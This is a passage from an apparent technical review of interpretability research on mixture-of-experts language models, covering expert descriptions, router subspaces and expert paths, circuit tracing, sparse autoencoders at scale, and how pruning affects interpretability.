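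RouterInterp averages each feature's positive contributions over tokens where the expert ran, subtracts the average over tokens where it did not, and keeps the 45 features with the largest differences. For each feature, it then collects two sets of passages in which the feature is active, one where the expert ran and one where it did not. The explainer compares the two sets, merges features that show the same pattern, and writes a single description.

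Descriptions of experts are usually longer than a sentence. For one randomly selected expert in gpt-oss-20b, the description covers injuries such as bruises, code and formal notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 made descriptions about 90 tokens longer and raised their scores by only about 0.03.

To test the descriptions, a scorer read 100 passages per expert. The expert ran in 15 of them, which is roughly how often the router selects an expert in these models. Lasy and colleagues applied the same test to the method of Herbst and colleagues.

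| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Lookup of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The scorer seems reliable enough for this comparison. On 150 examples, it agreed with human judges 86 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 percent. RouterInterp is clearly ahead, but its descriptions are far from exact. On gpt-oss-20b, slightly more than half of the passages that the scorer marked as active were inactive.

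### Why one method scores 0.8 and 0.3

Herbst and colleagues reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, while their method scored 0.31 on OLMoE in the later test. Lasy and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. One reason is the share of positive examples. As with the neuron probes, always answering "active" earns more when that share is high:

$$\text{10 of 20 positive:}\quad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

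$$\text{15 of 100 positive:}\quad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.15 \times 1}{0.15 + 1} \approx 0.26$$

An informative label also scores lower on the unbalanced test. Suppose the scorer uses it to recognize 80 percent of positive examples but wrongly accepts 20 percent of negative ones. On the balanced test, it finds 8 of 10 positives with 2 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.8. On the unbalanced test, it finds 12 of 15 positives but has 17 false alarms, and its F1 score falls to about 0.55. The change in balance would here explain about half of the fall from 0.8 to 0.31.

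The balance makes no difference to a label whose only fault is being too narrow, because such a label causes no false alarms. Some labels were clearly too narrow. Herbst and colleagues describe an OLMoE expert that runs after words such as "can" and promotes many kinds of verbs. The explainer labelled it as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, based on a few verbs like "prevail". With that label, the scorer accepted only one in ten of the expert's own examples. When Lasy and colleagues applied the method to OLMoE, 19 percent of the descriptions were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

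The choice of examples probably explains much of the remaining difference. With an even load, an OLMoE expert processes 250,000 of the 2 million tokens. The explainer's 20 snippets contain 640 tokens, or at most 0.26 percent of that total. Suppose the expert has ten unrelated jobs, each making up a tenth of its tokens, and its output is largest when it closes LaTeX braces. All 40 of its top snippets could then be LaTeX. The explainer would write a label about closing braces, and the scorer would find that it fits all ten positive examples and none of the negative ones, for an F1 score of 1. On a random sample of the expert's tokens, the same label would cover only 10 percent. Even with no false alarms, its score would be

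$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.18$$

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, studied a similar problem with descriptions of single neurons. They doubled the number of inputs that each correct description covered, which should lower its score. When they sampled inputs evenly, the correlation between description and activation fell for nearly every neuron. When half of the sample came from the neuron's strongest activations, the correlation fell for only about 60 percent of neurons, so descriptions that were too broad often went unnoticed. They also point out that a description is too narrow if it names just one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts. A test can reveal this only if it includes examples of the other concepts, which may be missing from the strongest activations.

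Many of the OLMoE labels look too broad. In layer 1, more than a dozen are small variations on "fragments of words in names and technical terms". Someone who knew only these labels could not tell which of the experts would run on a new word.

There is also a good argument for using the strongest examples, because they show where an expert changes the model's computation most. Lasy and colleagues instead count every selection equally, even if the expert then outputs almost nothing. A description of an expert's main effect need not predict all of its routing. Its accuracy as a summary depends on how much of the expert's output falls on tokens that fit the label, which neither group measured. The short label in the example would be reasonable if the LaTeX tokens accounted for 80 percent of the expert's total output, but misleading if they accounted for 15 percent.

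### One function, several topics

Both groups reject the idea that experts cover broad subjects such as biology, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An expert might, for example, close brackets in code, LaTeX and ordinary prose. Lasy and colleagues would probably find its features in several clusters, because descriptions of programming, mathematics and news articles differ in meaning. Herbst and colleagues would call it a task expert. One sentence could describe this expert, as long as it named the function and not the topics.

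The LaTeX expert in OLMoE's layer 15 may be partly like this. The tokens it promotes differ strongly from those promoted by other experts in the layer, scoring 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the tokens it receives hardly differ, scoring 0.07. Herbst and colleagues say it receives all kinds of tokens. These findings do not show that it closes brackets whenever it runs, since it could be doing something else, or very little, on most of its tokens.

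A label can also describe the topic of the text an expert responds to rather than the expert's function. The explainer labeled an expert in layer 9 as handling names and places from non-Western cultures, and the label scored 0.88. After a closer look, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert detects letter patterns such as "iy" and "aw", which are common in such names but also occur elsewhere. One of the expert's strongest examples was the name of a finance website, GuruFocus.com.

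Other mixtures are harder to explain by a shared function. Lasy and colleagues found an expert that responds to both C preprocessor directives and spices, which have no obvious reason to be processed in the same way. In the expert that covers bruises and diodes, some examples are pieces of longer words, such as "bruis" and "rect" (from "rectifiers"). These topics might both involve finishing words, but that would not explain the punctuation in code and mathematics.

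*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) translated what each of 8,192 experts writes to the residual stream into vocabulary words and examined the top ten for each. About 15 percent of the experts had words from a single coherent category. Another 8 percent turned one kind of concept into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12 percent mostly collected frequent tokens and other uninformative ones. The remaining 65 percent were moderately polysemantic. The small share of experts with coherent output may suggest that most lack one clear function, though a single function such as completing words can also produce a varied list.

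Lasy and colleagues suggest that routers may group tokens by function, but nobody has yet tested this directly. One test would be to compare an expert's outputs for tokens from different topics. Similar outputs would point to a single function, while different outputs from separate sets of neurons would support superposed specialization. Zhou and colleagues found that different subjects use different neurons within an expert, which favours separate computations, but different neurons can still produce similar outputs.

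The router's design makes the distinction less clear. A linear router sends similar vectors to similar experts, which seems to favour grouping by input, but in later layers two tokens can have similar vectors because they need the same continuation. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* shows that tokens with quite different vectors can receive similar router scores. Lasy and colleagues suggest that the combination of experts in a layer, or the path a token takes across layers, might be easier to describe than a single expert. Ye and colleagues argue for describing paths.

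### What the better descriptions require

Herbst and colleagues turned to experts partly to avoid training an SAE for every layer. RouterInterp needs those SAEs, so its higher scores weaken the claim that mixture-of-experts models offer interpretability without extra work. The extra work can be small, since Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs for four OLMoE layers in about two hours on one graphics processor. For gpt-oss-20b, they used existing SAEs with 131,072 features per layer. A model with hundreds of experts in each of 92 layers would need far more work.

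Only part of RouterInterp's success comes from the SAE. When Lasy and colleagues showed the explainer just the passages in which the expert ran, the descriptions scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.38 for the method based on peak output. Adding SAE features raised the score by about 0.08. Someone without an SAE can therefore learn a fair amount about when an expert runs. RouterInterp only explains why the router chooses an expert, so a researcher who wants to know what the expert then computes still has to examine its neurons or its output.

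## Following a computation through the layers of a mixture-of-experts model

A description of an expert covers one layer, but a token passes through dozens. Ye and colleagues think this is why single experts look polysemantic. In their view, each routing decision sorts tokens only coarsely, while the sequence of experts a token visits, its expert path, has a clear meaning. Other researchers have tried to trace circuits through MoE models with methods designed for dense ones.

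### What the router can read

Because the router is a linear map, Ye and colleagues could calculate exactly which part of the residual stream it ignores. Let $h$ be the vector the router reads and $R$ its weight matrix, with one row per expert. The scores are $s = Rh$. A singular value decomposition factors the matrix as

$$R = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one that together span everything the router responds to. Projecting $h$ onto these directions gives the visible part, and the remainder is the blind part:

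$$h_{\text{vis}} = VV^{\top}h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = h - VV^{\top}h$$

Since $V^{\top}V$ is the identity, $RVV^{\top} = R$. Therefore $Rh_{\text{blind}} = Rh - Rh = 0$, so the blind part cannot affect the scores at that layer.

Suppose the residual stream has three entries, and the scores for two experts are the first two entries. For $h = (2, 1, 5)$, the visible part is (2, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 to −5 doesn't affect which expert is selected, but it may change that expert's output, because the expert takes the whole vector as input.

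The visible part has at most as many dimensions as the layer has experts, which is 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. A direction that raises every expert's score equally is visible but changes neither the ranking of the experts nor their softmax weights.

### A signal that changes from layer to layer

Ye and colleagues ran six MoE models on about 2 million tokens of web text and trained probes to predict the top-ranked expert from each part.

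| Part the probe reads | Accuracy for the current layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

They conclude that the signal that drives routing at one layer becomes irrelevant at the next, and that experts use the blind part to prepare the next routing signal. The 99 percent accuracy mainly confirms the calculation, because a probe could reach it by copying the router's weights. The 35 percent is lower, but it is too high to call the signal irrelevant, since guessing among 32 to 128 evenly loaded experts would be right only about 1 to 3 percent of the time.

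The blind part's probe also has an advantage because it can use far more dimensions: 2,848 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 32 for the visible part's probe. A fairer comparison would use a random subspace with as many dimensions as the visible part.

The visible part also changed much more between neighbouring layers than the blind part, whose cosine similarity settled at 0.75 to 0.90. Much of this contrast would appear even if the residual stream stayed the same between two layers. In that case, if the two routers read unrelated random sets of 128 directions out of 2,048, the visible parts would have a similarity of about 0.06 and the blind parts about 0.94. The measurement therefore shows that routers at different layers read different directions, but not that experts rewrite the routing signal. Different directions may be enough for the argument about paths, since each layer would then sort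 tokens by a different criterion.

Ye and colleagues also found that routers give the most weight to entries of the residual stream that are already large. A probe given only the largest 2 percent of entries predicted the top expert with 31 to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 1 to 6 percent for a probe given a random 2 percent. They call the large entries causally sufficient to drive routing, but a probe can only show that they predict it. Information about language, token identity and position was mostly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This is somewhat surprising, because some of OLMoE's middle-layer experts closely followed individual tokens.

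### Expert paths in gpt-oss-20b

Ye and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish to study paths. They recorded each token's top-ranked expert at layers 8 to 16 and grouped tokens whose top-ranked experts matched at all nine layers.

Some groups clearly share a meaning across languages. One contains "overseas" and the Chinese words 海外 and 境外, which mean much the same. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", 血脂 (blood lipids) and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). A third contains the company names Adidas, McDonald and 联想 (Lenovo).

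In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they followed 500 colons through all 48 layers. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list or explanation, and colons in times such as 09:30 took visibly different paths. The type annotations come from code, so their paths could differ partly because of the surrounding text rather than the colon's function. The contrast between the other two is more convincing, because both occur in ordinary prose.

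Nine layers of 32 experts allow $32^9$ paths, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$. If all paths were equally likely, only one or two pairs among 10 million tokens would share a path. Ye and colleagues report thousands of coherent groups, so these groups did not arise by chance, and paths must depend strongly on the token and its context.

The readable paths may cover only a small share of tokens, because there are about 3.5 million possible paths for every token in the sample, and a researcher cannot label a path that only one token takes. Ye and colleagues do not report this share. For example, 5,000 readable paths with 20 tokens each would cover 1 percent of the sample. Shorter paths would cover more, but the tokens on each path would probably have less in common. Three layers allow only 32,768 paths, which average about 300 tokens each. Plotting readability against coverage for different path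 lengths would show whether any length achieves both.

### Whether paths are monosemantic

For their main quantitative test, Ye and colleagues used clusters of tokens instead of the expert paths themselves. They sorted tokens at each layer into 32 clusters, based on the visible part, the blind part or the whole residual stream. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers, sampled 100 groups of each kind and had an automated scorer reject the uninterpretable ones.

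| Basis of the clusters | Groups that passed | Different tokens per ten sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole residual stream | at least 95% | 1.4 |

The groups were about equally readable in all three cases, and the fourfold difference is in the variety of words. This suggests that the visible part groups different words with related meanings, while the blind part mostly groups repetitions of one word. It gives less support to Ye and colleagues' description of the visible clusters as substantially more monosemantic, because a group with ten copies of "cholesterol" is as monosemantic as one with "cholesterol", "sugar" and "grasa", though less informative.

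The high pass rate may come mainly from how finely the method divides the tokens. Requiring a match at nine layers leaves small groups of very similar tokens, which would probably look coherent in a dense model too. Ye and colleagues did not test a dense model or check whether a description of a path predicts which new tokens will take it. Lasy and colleagues ran that kind of test on single experts, which scored poorly, so running it on paths would be the natural way to compare the two.

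Each path also leaves out most of the experts that ran. gpt-oss-20b uses four per layer, and the top-ranked one may have as little as 25 percent of the routing weight. Each layer has 35,960 possible sets of four, which gives about $10^{41}$ paths over nine layers. If researchers required tokens to match on all four experts, they would find far fewer shared paths.

Following the top-ranked expert also assumes that the router's weight indicates which expert matters. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested several routing statistics in three MoE models, including how often the router uses an expert and how it distributes its weights. None reliably predicted how much an expert mattered under intervention. In OLMoE's last layer, the router's weight on the individual token was weakly related to the expert's importance, with an effect size of 0.23 standard deviations. The experts on a readable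 path may therefore have little effect on the model's output on those tokens.

### Why routing complicates circuit tracing

Researchers often use activation patching to find which parts of a model cause an output. They run the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, copy an activation from the normal run into the corrupted run, and measure how much this restores the right answer.

Another method is to draw an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. Researchers first replace each feed-forward network with a transcoder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how they add an error term for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the output on that prompt stays the same. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ as

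$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of $s$ on $t$. Researchers calculate $w_{s \to t}$ from the model's derivatives on that prompt and then treat it as fixed. In dense models of up to 14 billion parameters, this takes seconds to a couple of minutes per prompt.

Top-k selection makes both methods harder to interpret. When the score of an unselected expert $b$ rises just above that of the lowest-ranked selected expert $a$, the layer's output jumps by

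$$g\,(E_b(x) - E_a(x))$$

where $g$ is the routing weight at that rank. This weight is at most $1/k$, or 0.125 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so one swap usually changes a minor part of the output. But the change may alter the choice of experts at later layers.

Derivatives contain no information about such jumps. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, derive how the prediction error $C$ depends on the score of expert $j$:

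$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_y C \cdot (E_j(x) - y) & \text{if expert } j \text{ runs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the combined output of the selected experts. An unselected expert always gets zero, even if the model would have done much better with it. So an attribution graph built from derivatives can show how the chosen experts produced the answer, but not what would have happened with other experts.

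To measure how much the router's choice of experts matters, Yoon and colleagues took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and compared the router's choice in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 alternative sets of eight experts. For 79 percent of tokens, nearly every set gave the correct next token a very high probability, and the best set improved on the router's choice by only 0.2 percentage points. For the hardest 7 percent, the best set raised the correct token's probability from 40 to 61 percent. This gain overstates how badly the router chooses, because the researchers used the correct token to pick the best set, but it shows that the output can depend heavily on which experts run. Explanations that treat routing as fixed are probably least complete on these uncertain tokens.

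Each layer has 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight experts, too many to test. Yoon and colleagues drew their alternatives from the 32 highest-scoring experts, but even those allow 10.5 million sets.

A researcher who patches an activation must also decide whether to let the router select experts again. If it does, the result combines the effect of the activation with the effect of different experts. Holding the selection fixed separates the two effects, but the model may then run experts it would not normally use with that activation.

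### Tracing facts to experts

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) held routing fixed in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how much higher each model scored the right answer, "Virginia", than a wrong one, "Milan". They then added noise to the tokens that name the subject, which reduced this difference, and restored parts of the original computation at the last token.

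The researchers used 128 facts per model to choose a layer and an expert, then tested the choice on 128 others. In Qwen3, restoring the whole output of layer 44 raised the lead by 0.90. Restoring only expert 69's contribution raised it by 0.46, 51 percent as much, while restoring other active experts in the layer had much smaller effects on average. Substituting expert 69's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect, so its output depends on the particular fact.

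This is one of the better examples of localized computation in an MoE model, but expert 69 is not a store for one kind of fact. It probably has a more general role in producing answers, since Lu and colleagues only considered experts that ran on at least half of the first 128 facts. With an even load, each expert would run on about 6 percent of them. Restoring expert 69 also never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

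In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active expert. The two experts the router selected did better together than random pairs, so the effect came from the pair. Mixtral's computation was no easier to assign to a single expert than Qwen3's, even though Mixtral runs fewer experts per token. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 smaller experts may have narrower roles than Mixtral's eight, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

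Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, using its neurons instead of transcoder features. They traced 23 short prompts involving code, facts, arithmetic and other tasks, and added up the influence of each expert's neurons. Influence was very uneven, with an average Gini coefficient within a layer of 0.92, compared with 0.62 if the eight active experts had shared it equally. The top two routed experts in a layer had more than half of the routed experts' total influence.

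This suggests that a researcher may need to examine only one or two routed experts per layer. In most layers, however, the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts together. The researchers also inspected a few other MoE graphs by hand and found that the shared expert's neurons were largely polysemantic. They caution that the shared expert's large share of the influence may be an artefact of the method. If it is real, much of the computation goes through the one part of the layer where routing gives no evidence of function.

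### Dictionaries for the whole layer and for each expert

Researchers can train SAEs and transcoders, which are both dictionaries of features, at different places in an MoE model. An SAE on the residual stream works as it does in a dense model, because the model has already added the experts' outputs together. The Qwen Team released such SAEs for every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). In examples from the Qwen3 family, suppressing a feature for Chinese stopped a model from mixing Chinese into an English answer, and activating a different feature made it write in classical Chinese.

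These SAEs show what the model represents after each layer, but not which expert contributed it. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of Wide Experts* that standard experts all write to the same output coordinates, and found those coordinates less readable in a small MoE than in a dense model.

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 routed experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selects an expert, that expert's dictionary describes the expert's output with up to four features. After training on 10 million tokens, the dictionaries explained 51.8 percent of the variance in the experts' outputs.

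To test whether the experts' identities mattered, the researchers shuffled the dictionaries among the experts for every sequence of text, and the explained variance fell to 38.7 percent. Eight larger dictionaries with the same total number of features, assigned by the expert's rank in the router's scores, explained 48.1 percent. The advantage of separate dictionaries for each expert was larger for transcoders, where they explained 43.2 percent and the eight larger ones explained 34.7 percent.

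Part of this advantage arises because each expert has only 704 neurons, so its outputs span at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions, and a separate dictionary does not have to describe the rest. Bistras and Johnson did not compare their method with an SAE on the combined output or test whether any feature has a meaning that people can recognize. Nearly half of the variance also remained unexplained.

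Either approach takes a lot of compute and memory to cover a whole model. The larger Qwen-Scope SAEs have 131,072 features per layer. With an encoder and a decoder for each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they contain about 26 billion weights, nearly as many as the model. Separate dictionaries of the size that Bistras and Johnson used would need about 11 billion weights for all 30 layers of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. These dictionaries compute fewer features for each token, but they still took 10 to 16 percent longer to train than the eight larger dictionaries. Each dictionary learns only from the tokens its expert receives. For Kimi K3, 512 features per routed expert would total about 42 million, and each expert would receive less than 2 percent of the training tokens.

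Another problem with a transcoder for a whole MoE layer is that the layer may already have as many neurons as the transcoder has features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 131,584 neurons. They count each neuron as two potential features, one for positive and one for negative activations, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features could represent nearly all of them. But theirs matched only 26 percent of the neurons, or 44 percent when they started training from the neurons' weights. They doubt that a transcoder has much advantage over the original neurons unless it has far more features.

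### Tools for the largest models

Researchers have trained SAEs on much larger MoE models, but only on single layers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Both SAEs cover layer 37, according to Goodfire's model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. They contain features for behaviours such as backtracking, and strengthening a feature for division could change how the model handled a multiplication problem.

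Steering R1 was less predictable than steering other models. It failed at the start of the response and worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". When Goodfire steered some features too strongly, R1 went back to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent. Goodfire suspects that reasoning models detect their own confusion and correct for it. Strong steering might also change which experts run, though Goodfire does not discuss this.

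Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports the same kind of work on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The company recorded one layer's residual stream for 3 billion tokens, which took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each and filled about 33 terabytes after compression. At that rate, sixty layers would fill about two petabytes. The researchers could use the resulting SAE to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it.

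| Work | Model | What the dictionary describes | Layers covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Residual stream | All | Public SAEs for every layer |
| Bistras and Johnson | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Output of each routed expert | One | 51.8% of variance explained |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Input and output of the whole MoE layer | One | At most 44% of neurons matched |
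| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1 | Activations at layer 37 | One | Steering, with unexpected failures |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking | Residual stream | One | Steering during reasoning |

None of these dictionaries has produced a circuit that runs through several MoE layers. A researcher can use a single-layer SAE to find and strengthen a feature, but needs features at other layers to learn how the model computes or uses it. Anthropic researchers have traced circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one that tracks the length of a line of text to predict line breaks. Anthropic has not disclosed whether that model is an MoE, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers had to account for routing.

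## Before-and-after studies of pruning

Pruning allows a cleaner comparison than routing does, because researchers can take one finished model, remove some of its weights and measure it again.

### How developers choose which weights to remove

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole parts, such as experts. Most of the studies below used unstructured pruning, which leaves the number of neurons unchanged.

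The simplest criterion is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. A newer method, Wanda, also takes into account how strong each weight's input usually is. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the two scores as

$$S_{ij}^{\text{magnitude}} = |W_{ij}|, \qquad S_{ij}^{\text{Wanda}} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

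where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the norm of input $j$ over a small sample of text. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row.

Suppose a layer has four inputs with norms 1, 8, 2 and 3. Its weights and their Wanda scores are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.2 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 & -0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{\text{Wanda}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1.6 & 1.0 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 4.8 & 0.2 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

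At 50 percent sparsity, both methods keep 0.6 and 0.4 in the second row. In the first row, magnitude pruning keeps 0.9 and 0.5, while Wanda keeps −0.2 and 0.5 because the second input is so strong. If the inputs are uncorrelated, magnitude pruning changes the first output by a total squared error of $1.6^2 + 0.3^2 = 2.65$ over the sample. Wanda changes it by only $0.9^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.90$, even though it removes the largest weight in the matrix.

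Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, call the average of this squared error the perturbation energy. If pruning changes the weight matrix by $\Delta W$, it is

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = \text{tr}(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^{\top})$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$ records how strong the inputs are and how they vary together. Magnitude pruning ignores $\Sigma$, and Wanda uses only its diagonal, which contains the strength of each input. A more expensive method, SparseGPT, approximately minimizes the whole expression.

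It is unclear how many of the largest models in use in 2026 have been pruned. Gupte and colleagues describe pruning as a standard tool for deploying open-weight models, often applied after researchers have trained SAEs on the original model, but they give no usage figures. The leading open-weight models described earlier rely heavily on routing and low-bit formats for efficiency.

### Image networks

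Early before-and-after studies used image classifiers. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered whether pruning might reveal a simpler function by removing unnecessary weights, force the network to compress its concepts into a less readable form, or make no difference.

In "Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks", Frankle and Bau trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photo collection. They then repeatedly removed 20 percent of the remaining weights, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. To count interpretable units, they compared the image regions where each unit was most active with regions that people had labelled as particular colours, textures, objects or scenes. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap exceeded 5 percent of the two regions' combined area, a fairly lenient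 standard.

Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units and found that the number of interpretable ones held steady until 16.8 percent of the weights remained, then declined gradually. Accuracy changed in much the same way. The abstract gives the turning point as more than 90 percent of weights removed, but the detailed results show it closer to 83 percent. Frankle and Bau concluded that pruning had neither harmed nor improved interpretability up to that point.

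The total can stay steady while individual units change. After pruning removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 percent of those still detected the same concept. A researcher who reused the original labels for the originally interpretable units would be right about only about 56 percent of them. Some of this change probably came from the retraining, which restarted from near the beginning and allowed the network to learn new representations. Developers who prune a finished language model usually retrain it much less, if at all.

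The count also doesn't measure circuit size, where one might most expect pruning to help. If a unit with 512 inputs keeps 16.8 percent of them, only about 86 connections remain to be explained. Such a network could have smaller circuits even if its individual units were no easier to interpret, but Frankle and Bau did not look at circuits.

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, did find more interpretable neurons after pruning. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 image set in eight stages, removing 40 percent of the weights at each stage and resetting the rest to their random starting values. They counted interpretable neurons after each reset, before retraining. The number rose from stage to stage, mostly because of neurons for simple concepts such as colours, while the number of texture neurons fell. Since the remaining weights were random, the choice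 of which weights to remove must have carried some information about the images. The counts do not show whether pruning makes a working network easier to interpret, because the network had not yet been retrained.

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned another image network, GoogLeNet, by both structured and unstructured methods. Their automated score measured how well example images that activate a unit strongly or weakly indicate which new images will activate it. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, so a linear trend would explain less than 1 percent of the variation.

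The score has a serious weakness as a measure of understanding. Von Rad and Seuffert found that networks they did not retrain after pruning still scored highly, even though their predictions were nearly random, with accuracy as low as 0.1 percent. They point out that a network which mainly distinguishes colours could have very predictable units and still be useless as a classifier. A correlation near zero could also mean that a benefit from light pruning and a loss from heavy pruning cancelled out.

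Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of pattern in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* They pruned ResNet-18 by 10 to 70 percent, retraining it each time, and made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a prediction. They tested whether each map was faithful by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. Accuracy on intact images stayed between 83 and 86 percent at every pruning level.

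Maps based on simple gradients were most faithful at 20 percent pruning, which fits the conclusion that light pruning helps. But maps based on integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, hardly changed up to 20 percent and were most faithful at 50 to 70 percent. The evidence that heavy pruning does harm comes mainly from the researchers' inspection of the maps and of concepts extracted for one class, parachutes. At 10 to 20 percent pruning, these concepts still showed canopies and sky. From 30 percent they increasingly mixed in unrelated textures and scenes, and by 70 percent most were mixed or irrelevant. Establishing the pattern would take more classes and a numerical measure of coherence.

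### Old dictionaries on pruned language models

For language models, the practical question is often whether an SAE trained on the original model still works after pruning. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili tested this using published SAEs on four dense models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They removed half the weights without retraining the model or the SAE, so any change in the results had to come from pruning.

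They used several measures. One replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checks how much the model's predictions change. Another, spurious correlation removal, tests whether switching off a few features removes an unwanted association, such as between gender and profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the features for one concept leaves other concepts alone. The table gives averages over all layers of Gemma 2 2B, and higher scores are better in every row.

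| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved (KL score) | 0.987 | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Variance explained | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning reduced the measured selectivity of interventions on single concepts by about 71 percent, even though the SAE looks almost intact in the first row. Wanda reduced selectivity less, by about 27 percent.

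The theory explains why magnitude pruning does worst, but it predicts less than Gupte and colleagues suggest. They prove that perturbation energy limits how much the SAE's reconstruction can worsen, but more energy need not cause more damage. According to the theory, SparseGPT should have done best, but Wanda scored slightly higher on variance explained and both intervention measures in the two Gemma models. The middle layers were the most vulnerable overall even though they had the lowest perturbation energy of their own, which Gupte and colleagues attribute to damage that accumulates from earlier layers. The difference between layers also depends on the measure. Under magnitude pruning, spurious correlation removal fell by 57 percent in the middle layers and 18 percent in the late ones, while targeted probe perturbation fell by about 80 percent in both.

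A larger concern is that the pruned model predicted text poorly. Its perplexity was 212 after Wanda and 141 after SparseGPT. A perplexity of 212 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 212 possible next tokens. A model of this size that works well would typically have a perplexity of around 10 on ordinary text. Removing fewer weights from the early layers and more from the later ones lowered the figures to 148 and 98, which are still very high. The SAE scores do not reflect this damage because they measure how well the SAE describes the pruned model, not how well that model works.

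Training a new SAE on the pruned model may not help much. In their 2025 experiments, Gupte and colleagues found that the original SAE was slightly worse overall than one trained on the Wanda-pruned Gemma 2 2B, although it preserved the model's predictions a little better on one layer's attention output (0.852 versus 0.824).

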